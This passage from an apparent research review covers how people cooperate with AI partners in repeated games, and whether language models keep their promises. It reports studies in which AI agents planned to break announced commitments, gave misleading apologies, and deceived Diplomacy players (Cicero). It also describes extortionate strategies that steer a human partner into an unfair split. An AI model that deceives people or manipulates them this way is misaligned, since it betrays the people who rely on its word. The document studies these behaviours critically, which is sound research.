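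A partner's behavior can also matter a great deal, whatever its label. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* describes an experiment that presented the same programmed strategies to some people as a bot and to others as a human. With the label held constant, the odds that people cooperated were about 2.5 times as high with a tit-for-tat partner as with one that chose at random. Cooperation stayed high with the tit-for-tat partner but declined with the random one. The experiment also found evidence that the effects of playing with bots carried over into later games with other people. A badly designed program could therefore reduce cooperation among people who never deal with it, even if its partners are told that it is a machine.

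## Conversation with language-model partners

S#'s designers wrote every phrase the program could send, and people mostly replied from a list. A language model can respond to anything a person writes, so the two can discuss a plan and settle its details. But the model has no single strategy tying its actions to its messages, as S# does, so it might not keep its promises. Anwar and Georgalos tested whether people would still cooperate with such a partner in repeated games when they knew it was an AI.

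### Seven games with GPT-5.2

The 234 participants, recruited through two British university laboratories, each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a continuation probability of 0.8. In each round, both players earned 30 points if they cooperated and 17 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator nothing. Every session used the same game lengths, which added up to 30 rounds, an average of just over four per game.

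In three of the four groups, the partner was GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, and the instructions told participants that they would play with an AI chatbot. The model started each game with no memory of earlier ones. One of these groups could not chat with it, another could chat for three minutes before each game, and the third could chat for two minutes before every round. The fourth group played with other participants and could chat for 40 seconds before every round.

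With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium at any continuation probability of 0.35 or more. At 0.8, a player choosing between grim trigger and constant defection should choose grim trigger if they think the partner is at least 27% likely to choose it too. Cooperating was therefore a reasonable choice even without talk.

| Partner and chat | Participants | Person cooperated | Both cooperated |
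|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 49% | 45% |
| AI, chat before each game | 72 | 84% | 81% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% |
| Person, chat before every round | 54 | 76% | 69% |

Being able to chat with the AI raised people's cooperation by about 36 percentage points. In the first round, people cooperated in 58% of games without chat and about 90% with chat. The AI opened with cooperation in at least 89% of games in every group, so this difference came from the people.

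Without chat, people who distrusted the AI earned less as a result, because its moves mostly fitted tit-for-tat. Against a partner following that rule, someone who always defects can expect 105 points a game, while someone who always cooperates can expect 150. Anwar and Georgalos paid each participant for one randomly chosen game at £0.08 a point, so the difference was worth £3.60.

Experience partly made up for the lack of chat. Without chat, mutual cooperation rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. In the groups that chatted with the AI, it stayed at around 80% throughout, so a gap of about 30 points remained at the end.

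Chatting before every round added less than one point to the effect of chatting once. Dvorak and Fehrler found that it added about 11 points in games between people, but random errors in those games could look like betrayals. The games with the AI had no such errors, and the AI seldom defected first, so there was little for further chat to repair.

### Two ways to compare the AI with a person

Under the every-round chat rule, people cooperated in 85% of rounds with the AI and 76% with another person. The difference of about eight points was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051), and it shrank to three points in the last three games. The gap in mutual cooperation was larger, at 14 points.

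Mutual cooperation also depends on the partner, and when a person cooperated with the AI, the AI almost always cooperated too. In pairs of people, one player cooperated and the other defected in about 15% of rounds. The 14-point gap therefore partly reflects how reliably the AI cooperated, and the eight-point gap is a better measure of how willing people were to cooperate with it.

The evidence for the larger gap is also weaker than its p-value (p < 0.001) suggests. The test treats the 54 people in the human group as independent, but two people who play together have the same record of mutual cooperation.

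### Which rules people seemed to follow

Two people can cooperate equally often even if one does so whatever happens and the other only because the partner does. To tell such people apart, Anwar and Georgalos estimated what share of each group followed each of six rules.

The method assumes that each person follows one rule but makes the opposite choice by mistake with probability γ. The likelihood of a person's choices under a given rule is then

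(1 − γ)^(choices that fit) × γ^(choices that do not fit).

If γ is 0.1, a rule that fits 29 of someone's 30 choices is 81 times as likely to produce them as a rule that fits 27. The method finds the mix of rules that makes the choices of the whole group most likely. These were the estimates:

| Rule | AI, no chat | AI, chat before each game | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
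| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Punish for two rounds | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |
| Repeat what paid well, otherwise switch | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |

The clearest result is that constant defection almost disappeared wherever people could chat. Anwar and Georgalos also conclude that people reciprocate with a human partner but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. They infer this because tit-for-tat vanished and the share of people who always cooperated rose from 15% to 40%.

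That conclusion goes further than the data allow. As long as nobody has defected, every rule in the table except constant defection prescribes cooperation, so it is impossible to tell from players' choices which of these rules they are following. Only rounds after a defection can separate the rules, and these made up 16% of rounds in the group that chatted with the AI every round, compared with 29% between people. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in unconditional cooperation runs from −1 to 52 points. The interval for the fall in tit-for-tat, 17 to 62 points, excludes zero, but that estimate depends on the same small set of informative rounds.

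Another problem with calling these people unconditional cooperators is that when cooperation with the AI broke down in this group, the person had defected first 95% of the time. The method would fit someone who betrays the AI once, accepts its retaliation in the next round and then goes back to cooperating better with "always cooperate" plus one mistake than with tit-for-tat, because a tit-for-tat player would have answered the retaliation with another defection. Some of the 40% may therefore have tried to exploit the AI and given up, while others may have been ready to punish it but never had a reason to.

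### Who kept promises and carried out threats

Anwar and Georgalos wrote a program that sorts the messages in the conversations by matching them against prepared patterns. On messages held back for testing, it agreed with the final human coding of the stated strategy 87% of the time.

The AI talked much more about rules than people did. In chats before a game, 98% of its contributions stated a rule for the repeated game and 96% contained a threat of punishment, compared with 21% and 11% for people talking to it. When people chatted with each other, their typical contribution was two words long, and the program found no threats. This fits Dvorak and Fehrler's finding that people seldom threaten one another, even when they agree to cooperate.

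When speakers promised to cooperate if their partner did, they kept the promise 94% of the time after chats before a game and 98% of the time with chat in every round. Threats seemed much less reliable. Of the 108 that could be checked, 50% led to a defection. Anwar and Georgalos therefore describe threats as largely bluff.

Both results mostly describe GPT-5.2's behavior, because the figures combine the AI's statements with people's. With chat in every round, the AI made about 510 of the 520 conditional promises and 544 of the 558 threats. People stated only 26 rules in those chats that could be checked, and they followed 22 of them. Those 26 cases are too few to support the suggestion that people feel bound by promises to a machine as they do by promises to a person.

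The 50% may also understate how many threats the AI carried out. It is based on threats sent just after the partner had defected, and a threat counts as carried out only if the speaker defected in the next round. A speaker who did not punish the first defection but threatened to punish a second would count as bluffing, even though the partner had not yet defected again.

### What the design leaves open

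A March 2026 version of the paper included only the two groups that chatted with the AI, 126 people in all, and compared them with Dvorak and Fehrler's human pairs. Those pairs came close to full cooperation, while cooperation with the AI leveled off at around 82%. Anwar and Georgalos concluded then that people cooperate with an AI but do not come to trust it as they trust each other. After running their own human group, they found that cooperation with the AI was no lower than between people. The conclusion depended on the comparison group, so the details of the new groups are important.

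The two new groups, one without chat and one with human partners, played in Birmingham because the Lancaster laboratory had run out of participants. The people who chatted with the AI had played in Lancaster. Any difference between the two student populations could therefore affect both the comparison of chat with no chat and the comparison of AI with human partners. Anwar and Georgalos expect no such difference, since recruitment, instructions and software were the same, but they can't check this.

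People could really be ten points less cooperative with the AI than with each other only if the Birmingham students were about 18 points less cooperative than the Lancaster students. That is possible, but it would be a large gap between similar groups. Even then, half of the 36-point effect of talk would remain. The evidence that talk helps is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that the machine penalty disappears.

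People also had 120 seconds to chat with the AI but only 40 seconds with each other, because the model needed time to respond. Having less time to reach an agreement may have reduced cooperation between human pairs, though their very short messages suggest that many did not feel the need to say more.

The experiment also had no group of people who played each other in silence, so it can't show whether talk helps more with an AI than with a person. In Dvorak and Fehrler's study, people playing each other without talk cooperated in 26% of rounds, compared with 49% for people playing the silent AI in this experiment. But the errors in Dvorak and Fehrler's games raised the belief needed for cooperation from 27% to 40%, so some of that gap comes from the errors rather than the partner.

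### Single games and new partners

In an experiment from *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models* (Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov, 2025), 192 people played a single prisoner's dilemma with a person or a language model, and half could communicate first. Communication raised the likelihood of cooperation by 88% with both kinds of partner, but people still cooperated less with language models. Across this experiment and another in which 100 people played 30-round games, cooperation with language models was about 10 to 15 percentage points lower than with people.

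The number of rounds may explain why this result differs from that of Anwar and Georgalos. In a single game, people cooperate mainly out of concern for the partner and a sense of obligation, which are often weaker toward a machine. In a repeated game, even a selfish player can gain by cooperating, and talk can make that gain clear. Talking about a plan could therefore raise cooperation with an AI to the level seen with human partners in repeated games, without making people care more about the AI.

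Repeated games without conversation before play don't test this idea. Anwar and Georgalos mention one such experiment, by Jiang, Wang and Hui (2025), in which people and language models were broadly cooperative over a fixed number of rounds.

Another set of experiments varied how the model was told to behave. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, describe what appears to be an earlier version of the study of fair language models discussed in the previous section. They recruited 1,152 students in China, who met each partner only once. The AI partners used GPT-4 with one of three instructions:

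- **Cooperative:** care about the other player's payoff as well as its own.
- **Fair:** maximize its own payoff while caring about fairness, and put its own interests somewhat ahead of the other player's.
- **Selfish:** care only about its own payoff.

When people knew their partners were machines, they cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative model than with people, and nearly a full standard deviation less with the selfish one. With the fair model, the difference was only 0.11 standard deviations and not statistically significant. But with 144 people in each group, the data are still consistent with a drop in cooperation of up to about a third of a standard deviation.

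People rated the cooperative model more trustworthy and more likable than human partners, and it always kept its promises. Yet many agreed to cooperate with it and then defected. Defecting against a cooperator earned them only 0.6 yuan more (80 points instead of 70) and cut the partner's payoff from 70 points to 10.

Knowing that the partner was a machine seems to have mattered a good deal. When Wang and colleagues ran the same games with other students who knew only that a partner might be a machine or a person, cooperation with the cooperative model was just 0.19 standard deviations lower than cooperation between people. People were apparently less willing to take advantage of a generous partner who might be human.

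The fair model sometimes agreed to cooperate and then defected. Expert raters attributed most of these defections to fear of being exploited or ending up behind. Across the three kinds of model, people cooperated most with those that occasionally broke promises. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people respond well to human-like reciprocity, in which a player cooperates but stops if the other player does not.

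These results don't show that breaking promises wins cooperation, because nobody varied promise-breaking on its own, and the fair model differed from the others in its messages and reached agreements more often. The games also gave it no honest way to retaliate, since a player who meets each partner once can avoid exploitation only by defecting in that round, even after agreeing to cooperate. In a repeated game, a program can keep its promises and punish a betrayal in the next round, as S# does.

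### Different models make different partners

People's cooperation with GPT-5.2 depended partly on how it played, and earlier models played differently. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that first defection. Changing the names and order of the options, or giving the payoffs in points, dollars or coins, made no difference.

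Akata and colleagues then told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and cooperate from then on. GPT-4 defected in every round, which earned it the most points. But when they told it in a single sentence that its partner sometimes made mistakes, it became more forgiving and began cooperating again in the third round.

GPT-4's refusal to forgive is less damning because the model had been told how many rounds there would be. Reasoning backward from a known last round leads to constant defection, so the refusal could be good strategy as well as retaliation. The model also had to give its choice as a single word, with no room to reason first.

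GPT-5.2 opened more cooperatively, but without chat it almost always punished a defection, for 2.4 rounds on average. It often kept punishing until the game ended, though games lasted only about four rounds. It may also have been responding to people who kept defecting, as tit-for-tat would. With chat before every round, punishments averaged only 0.85 rounds, so conversation may have helped both players return to cooperation.

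Other models differ again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares people with several of them:

| Player | Same partner throughout | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 29% |
| Gemma | 93% | 88% |
| Phi | 28% | 50% |
| Qwen | 100% | 100% |

People cooperated much less when they could not expect to meet the same partner again, as the theory of repeated games predicts. Most of the models did not adjust in this way. A model like Qwen that cooperates in every round gives its partner no selfish reason to cooperate, and the results of Wang and colleagues suggest that many people would take advantage of it. The high cooperation with GPT-5.2 therefore may not extend to language models in general.

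The choice of game also matters. All the experiments on conversation described here used the prisoner's dilemma, in which the fair plan is obvious. Akata and colleagues also had GPT-4 play a game in which two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. The fair solution is to take turns. GPT-4 failed to match a partner who alternated, but did better when asked to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. S# had to solve similar problems in the Alternator Game and the Block Game. It is still unknown how well people and a language model would agree on turns through conversation.

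### Whether talk or reliable cooperation earns the result

GPT-5.2 talked about cooperation and also cooperated, so either its messages or its actions could explain why people cooperated with it. In the group without chat, the model also opened with cooperation in nearly every game, but people cooperated in only half of the rounds, so its actions alone don't explain the cooperation seen with chat.

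Talk does not seem to be enough either if the partner doesn't keep its word. The selfish model in the study by Wang and colleagues reached agreements about as often as people did with each other, but it frequently broke them, and people cooperated with it least. In an earlier experiment, *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60 to 80% of participants proposed, promised and chose cooperation when their partner proposed it and kept its word, whether that partner was a person or an AI. They cooperated less with uncooperative partners.

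The most likely explanation is that the conversation and the AI's conduct work together. Before the first round, a person can't see how the AI will play, but being told its rule gives them a reason to try cooperating. After that, they can compare its actions with what it announced. If the conversation started cooperation and the AI's conduct then kept it going, that would explain why one conversation before the game was enough. Anwar and Georgalos did not test this directly, because they had no version of GPT-5.2 that talked about cooperation and then defected.

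It is also unclear whether people needed a conversation or only the information in it. In one of Duffy and colleagues' games, 76% of students opened with cooperation after being told that the computer would play grim trigger. That is closer to the roughly 90% who did so after chatting with GPT-5.2 than to the 58% who did so without chatting. However, the GPT-5.2 games had a longer expected future and more favorable payoffs, which would raise cooperation anyway. If a one-line description of the AI's rule worked as well as a chat, companies could get most of the benefit from a plain statement that anyone can check against the AI's behavior.

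## Whether an AI's promises can be believed

Plainly stating an AI's rule helps people only if the AI then follows it. Unlike S#, a language model can write its promise in one step and choose its move in another, so it can send the same promise whether it then cooperates or defects.

How much a promise should change a listener's mind depends on how many defectors also make it. Take the running example with a continuation probability of 0.6, where cooperating pays only if the partner is more than 50% likely to be a cooperator, and suppose the listener puts that chance at 40%. If every cooperator promises to cooperate and half of the defectors do too, the chance that a partner who promises is a cooperator is

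0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 57%,

which is enough. If every defector makes the promise, the chance stays at 40% and the listener has learned nothing. Defectors gain when others believe them, so promises stay informative only if something discourages defectors from making them.

### When honest signals survive

In *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, Song, Shen and Han (2025) study this problem with an evolutionary model in which simulated players copy strategies that earn more than their own. No people or language models took part. Two players can each signal that they intend to cooperate before playing one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and mutual defection earns nothing. A lone defector earns 1 + r and the partner loses r, so a larger r makes the dilemma harder.

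Three of the strategies matter most here. A conditional cooperator signals, and cooperates only if the partner signals too. A false signaller signals and always defects. A silent defector sends no signal and defects. The first two pay a small cost, γ, for the mental effort of responding to others or deceiving them. With r = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, the player in each row earns:

| | Partner is a conditional cooperator | Partner is a false signaller | Partner is a silent defector |
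|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperator** | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| **False signaller** | 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| **Silent defector** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A false signaller earns 0.2 more than a conditional cooperator against anyone who signals. But once false signallers mostly meet each other, silent defectors earn more than they do, because sending a false signal lowers a player's payoff. Conditional cooperators can in turn beat silent defectors, but only if at least a tenth of the players they meet are also conditional cooperators.

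In a large population where anyone can meet anyone, a few conditional cooperators can't reach that share. Song and colleagues simulated such a population and found that false signallers took over if reasoning didn't reduce a player's earnings, and silent defectors took over if it reduced them by 0.1. Cooperation survived only when players copied each other almost regardless of earnings.

The result changed when players sat on a grid and met only their four neighbours. Two adjacent conditional cooperators surrounded by silent defectors each earn 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6, while the defectors around them earn nothing, so honest signalling can spread from a very small group. False signallers then exploit the group, silent defectors displace the false signallers, and the cycle starts again. With the values in the table, all three strategies survived. When reasoning did not reduce payoffs, silent defectors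 had no advantage over false signallers, and the false signallers dominated the grid as well.

The 2025 model left out half of the possible strategies. Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026) added the rest in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*. Talk still did little for cooperation in the fully mixed population, but on the grid high cooperation now extended to about r = 0.3, up from 0.15 in the smaller model. False signallers were fragile, but at r = 0.2 and a reasoning cost of 0.1 they still kept cooperation low by exploiting conditional cooperators. At 0.18, the cost was too high for lying to be worthwhile, and cooperation recovered.

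In milder dilemmas, one of the added strategies helped sustain cooperation. It never signals and cooperates only with partners who also stay silent, so silence itself works as a signal. The conclusions of such models can therefore depend on which strategies the researchers include.

These models describe strangers who meet once and have no reputation. People who play repeatedly with one partner are better protected, because a partner who lies to them faces their response in later rounds. However, a company's program may talk to thousands of people who never compare experiences, which is closer to the fully mixed population. Companies also don't choose language models by their earnings in a prisoner's dilemma, so the theory can't predict how honest a particular language model will be.

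### Private plans and public announcements

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested three language models directly: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. All the players were AI agents. In the main experiment, five copies of one model played ten rounds together, and each round had three stages:

1. Each agent wrote a private plan, stating what it intended to do and what it would tell the others.
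2. The agents announced their intended actions in turn, and each could see the earlier announcements.
3. After seeing all the announcements, each agent chose its actual action.

The agents then learned what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each of the others, from 1 to 5. They saw their own ratings again when planning the next round. Shi and colleagues repeated this 20 times for each model and game, which gives 1,000 decisions per combination.

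An agent breaks its commitment when its action differs from its announcement. GPT-5.2 broke its commitments in 15.3% to 96.7% of decisions, depending on the game, Claude Opus 4.6 in 0% to 61.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick in 10.2% to 98.6%. The bracketed figures in the table give the share of these breaches that were already in the agent's private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
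|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma: five diners split the bill equally | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar: going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons: a lake collapses if overfished | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: someone must give up a reward or all may lose | 29% (4.5%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
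| Public Goods: players pay into a shared fund | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link: the lowest effort limits everyone's reward | 15% (76%) | 0% (no breaches) | 25% (75%) |

Across all 18 combinations, agents broke about half of their announcements, and about four in five of those breaches were planned. No model was simply honest or dishonest. The paper's summary exaggerates this variation by reporting that a single model ranged from 0% to 98.6%, since the first figure is Claude's and the second is Llama's. The summary also reports that more than 96% of GPT-5.2's breaches in the bar game were planned, but the share in the detailed results is about a third.

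Many unplanned breaches may be reasonable changes of mind. If an agent says it will go to the bar and then learns that the other four are going, it does better to stay home. Its announcement turned out to be false, but it may have matched the agent's plan at the time.

### Becoming honest about defecting

Some models broke a smaller share of their announcements as the game went on. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude's share fell from 100% in the first round to 6% in the second and then stayed between 12% and 28%. In Public Goods, GPT-5.2's share fell from 97% to 5% over the ten rounds, and Claude's fell from 100% to 8%. But GPT-5.2's share stayed at 90% or more throughout the Diner's Dilemma, as did Llama's in the bar game. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's share rose from 10% to 33%.

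Greater honesty did not always mean greater cooperation. Claude's agents earned about 2.00 a round throughout the Diner's Dilemma, the payoff when everyone orders the expensive dish. They mostly stopped saying they would order the cheap dish, but they kept ordering the expensive one. GPT-5.2's earnings in Public Goods similarly settled at about 5, the payoff when nobody contributes. Only Claude's earnings in that game suggest cooperation, rising from 5.00 to 6.07, out of 7.50 if everyone contributed everything.

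The instructions may also partly explain the high rates of commitment breaking in the first round. In the prompts they published, Shi and colleagues told agents to maximize their outcome but did not mention before the first round that the game would be repeated. An agent that expects a single round has no future cooperation to protect. The later falls in commitment breaking fit this explanation, but the models could also have learned from the results.

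### A broken announcement that hurts nobody

In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the diner and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. If all five order the cheap dish, each gains $3. If one switches to the expensive dish, the bill rises from $10 to $16, so that diner gains 10 − 16/5 = $6.80 and the others gain $1.80 each. If everyone switches, each gains $2.

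GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke their announcements almost equally often in this game, but the GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive dish and earned $2.00 each, while the Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned $2.99 each. The Llama agents' false announcements didn't harm the other diners, because every diner is better off when someone else orders the cheap dish.

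A count of broken announcements can't measure harm, because harm depends on what the listener would have done otherwise and who gained from the difference. Even a falsehood that is harmless at the time may do damage later, since it teaches listeners to ignore announcements. The Llama agents gave each other an average trust rating of only 1.07 out of 5, although they cooperated almost perfectly.

### What a written plan can prove

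A plan such as "announce the cheap dish, order the expensive one" may not prove intent to deceive, because the plan is itself text that the model generated. Shi and colleagues warn that it may not reflect the process that led to the choice. The prompts also showed each agent its plan again before it announced and before it acted, which probably made it more likely to follow the plan.

Agents answered separate questions in the planning stage about what they would do and what they would say, which may even have encouraged deception. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Poje and colleagues (2024) in which private deliberation increased strategic deception by language models. Shi and colleagues advise against using their own rates as estimates for deployed systems.

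An agent's private plan can still be useful for predicting a broken promise, whatever it reveals about intent. By the paper's figures, a monitor that flagged every announcement that differed from the plan would have caught about 79% of the breaches, and about 90% of its warnings would have been correct. The person who receives the promise usually can't see the plan, so this check is mainly available to whoever runs the model.

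### Whether cooperation follows an apology

An apology after a betrayal often contains a promise to do better. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models keep such promises, in an experiment without human participants. They told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had supposedly ended. Each copy decided whether to apologize, saw the other's message and chose its next move.

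After a round in which one agent had defected on a cooperative partner, the agents that apologized went on as follows:

| Model | Apologizing agent cooperated | Its partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always cooperated after apologizing, but their partners often defected anyway. Claude cooperated 73% of the time after apologizing and 41% of the time when it had not, so its apology was some evidence that it would cooperate. Mistral's apologies could be misleading. After both agents had defected, it cooperated 49% of the time if it apologized and 94% if it did not. When its partner had betrayed it, Mistral apologized nearly every time but then cooperated only about 20% of the time.

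In a second experiment, an agent could back its apology by taking on some of its partner's penalty points. In theory, this should make the apology more credible, because an agent that plans to defect again has less reason to accept the points. After betraying a partner, GPT-5.5 took on points in 29 of 30 cases and Gemini in 8 of 30, and mutual cooperation followed every time. Mistral took on points in all 30 cases, but mutual cooperation followed only once. For Claude, mutual cooperation followed 3 of the 14 apologies in which it took on points and 9 of the 16 in which it did not.

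The payments were a weak test of the theory because the points affected nothing after the next move. Each model also chose when to apologize and how much to pay, so the experiment can't show that an apology or a payment caused the cooperation that followed.

Some broken promises look more like confusion than deceit. The game labelled defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", and Claude sometimes suggested that both agents cooperate by choosing Option A. Similarly, in all 30 cases where Mistral had cooperated and its partner had not, it encouraged both to choose Option A and then did so itself. An agent that does this makes the move it named but breaks its promise to cooperate. A proposal that names a move is therefore easier to check than a general promise to cooperate only if the listener knows what the move does.

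People may judge apologies by features that do little to predict the apologizer's next move. As Ufeoshi and colleagues recount, Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009) found that people consider costly apologies more sincere, and Kim and Song (2021) found that the effect of an apology from an intelligent agent depends on its presentation and on who takes the blame. None of these features would have shown people whether Mistral was about to cooperate.

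### Talk between language models

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, found that the effect of messages between language models depends on the model and the language used. They had pairs of GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick agents play the prisoner's dilemma for one or ten rounds, with or without exchanging a message before each move.

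Messages helped the Llama agents cooperate in Arabic and, in most versions of the game, in English. They made cooperation worse in Vietnamese. Messages slightly reduced cooperation among GPT-4o agents in all three languages. In a game where two players want to match but prefer different options, GPT-4o agents coordinated better over time without messages.

Buscemi and colleagues also told each agent to be cooperative or selfish, so the results may not describe the models' ordinary behaviour. They ran the tests in July 2025, and newer models may differ. Still, the results don't support the idea that communication reliably makes models cooperate.

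Outcomes can be especially uneven when different models play together. Shi and colleagues placed one Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents in the Diner's Dilemma. The Llama agent earned $0.82 a round and the others $2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned only $0.02 against their $2.62. It earned even less when it spoke last, after hearing the others' announcements.

Shi and colleagues think that Llama treats announcements as commitments, whereas GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. That may be part of the reason, but Llama agents playing among themselves ordered the cheap dish even though the others had announced the expensive one. Llama may be more inclined to order the cheap dish, whatever the others announce. The pattern reversed in one case, when two Llama agents playing with three GPT-5.2 agents earned $2.85 more than their partners.

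Pairings of Claude and GPT-5.2 show why trust ratings can mislead. In the first round, both models usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, both announced the expensive dish. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4, although nobody earned more than before. The ratings had come to measure whether the partner's announcements were accurate, not whether the partner cooperated.

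### Promises made to people

GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma but seems to have kept nearly all its conditional promises to cooperate in Anwar and Georgalos's games with people. This difference shows that a model's record in one setting is a poor guide to whether it will keep its promises in another. It can't show whether GPT-5.2 treats people differently from other AI agents, because the two experiments also used different games, group sizes and instructions.

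People seem willing to act on an AI's word before they have any evidence that it will keep it, since chatting with GPT-5.2 made them much more likely to cooperate in the first round. They were less willing to trust the word of the selfish model in Wang and colleagues' study, even after reaching agreements with it.

Researchers were already arguing about AI promises to people before these experiments. In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, a program that had played the board game Diplomacy against people online. Diplomacy players negotiate in private and can break any deal. Meta described Cicero as largely honest. Like S#, Cicero based its messages on the moves it was planning.

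Park and colleagues disputed the claim in a 2024 survey of AI deception, which Shi and colleagues cite. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England and then promised England protection. Park and colleagues argue that a later change of plan can't explain the promise to England, because Cicero made it after agreeing to the attack.

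## Steering a human partner to an outcome that costs them

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a program can profit at its partner's expense just by choosing carefully when to cooperate, without breaking a promise or even sending a message. How much the partner loses depends on what their earnings are compared with. In the running example, a partner who earns 38 points a round gets more than the 20 from mutual defection but much less than the 60 from mutual cooperation.

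### A fixed share of the gains

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that simple strategies can force a partner to accept an unfair split, which game theorists had long assumed was impossible. They called these strategies extortionate. The extorting player picks a multiple, such as 3, and plays so that its average gain over mutual defection is three times its partner's, whatever the partner does.

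The program needs to remember only the previous round. In the running example, it can take its own gain over 20 points, subtract three times the person's gain, and use the result to set its chance of cooperating next:

| Last round | Program's gain | Person's gain | Program's gain minus 3 × person's | Chance that the program cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 40 | 40 | −80 | 1 − 80/520 = 85% |
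| Only the program cooperated | −20 | 80 | −260 | 1 − 260/520 = 50% |
| Only the person cooperated | 80 | −20 | 140 | 140/520 = 27% |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Dividing by 520 turns the scores into probabilities, though any divisor of at least 260 would work. After cooperating, the program switches to defection with probability 80/520 if the person cooperated and 260/520 if the person defected. After defecting, it switches back with probability 140/520 if the person cooperated, and never if the person defected. Over a long game, it must switch in each direction about equally often, so the scores in the fourth column average to zero. The program's average gain is then three times the person's.

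The person can't change this ratio, but can change how much there is to divide:

| How often the person cooperates | Person's average | Program's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20 | 20 |
| In half of the rounds, at random | 30 | 51 |
| Always | 38 | 75 |

If the person always cooperates, the program cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. The person then averages 60 × 7/11 ≈ 38 points, and the program averages 60 × 7/11 + 100 × 4/11 ≈ 75. Someone who cares only about points should therefore always cooperate, even though the program gains three points for every point they gain. A higher multiple raises the program's best score toward about 87 but lowers the person's toward 20, where they have no reason to cooperate.

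With a multiple of 1, the same method can produce tit-for-tat, which is a fair rule. Extortion is a lopsided version of that rule, so it can be hard to recognize from a few rounds.

A person who refuses to cooperate gives up 18 points a round and lowers the program's score by 55. Press and Dyson compare this choice to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusing makes sense if the program might reduce its demand. S# can, because its aspiration level falls when a partner resists, but a program with a fixed extortionate strategy never will.

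### How people responded to extortion

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether people would give in to extortion. Sixty biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds against a program without being told what kind of opponent they had. The payoffs had the same proportions as in the running example, with €0.30 each for mutual cooperation.

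Two of the four programs were extortionate, with multiples of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous, meaning that when the players earned less than mutual cooperation would have given them, the program's shortfall was larger than the person's. The person could expect to earn the most against each of the four programs by always cooperating.

The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, as the theory predicts. But they earned only €0.19 to €0.21 a round, less than the generous programs, which earned about €0.24. People cooperated in 34% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 68% with the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people playing with extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one person in 30 playing with generous ones.

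People earned an average of €17.65 with the strongly extortionate program and €26.78 with the strongly generous one, including a €10 participation fee. Someone who always cooperated with the strongly extortionate program could have expected about €21.45, so refusing to cooperate explains roughly €3.80 of the €9.13 difference. The remaining €5.30 or so reflects the program's harsher terms.

Hilbe and colleagues interpret the resistance as costly punishment for unfairness. When people cooperated 10% less with the strongly extortionate program, they lost €0.011 a round and the program lost €0.029. More than half of the participants said a concern for equality affected their decisions. The researchers doubt that people simply had too little time to learn that cooperation paid, because people did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complex.

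A simpler explanation, which that argument does not rule out, is that people tended to copy their partner's last move. They cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. Someone who copies the last move will soon cooperate steadily with a generous program, which starts by cooperating. The extortionate programs start by defecting and never cooperate after mutual defection, so with the same habit both sides end up defecting every round, even if the person has no wish to punish.

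### When extortion succeeds

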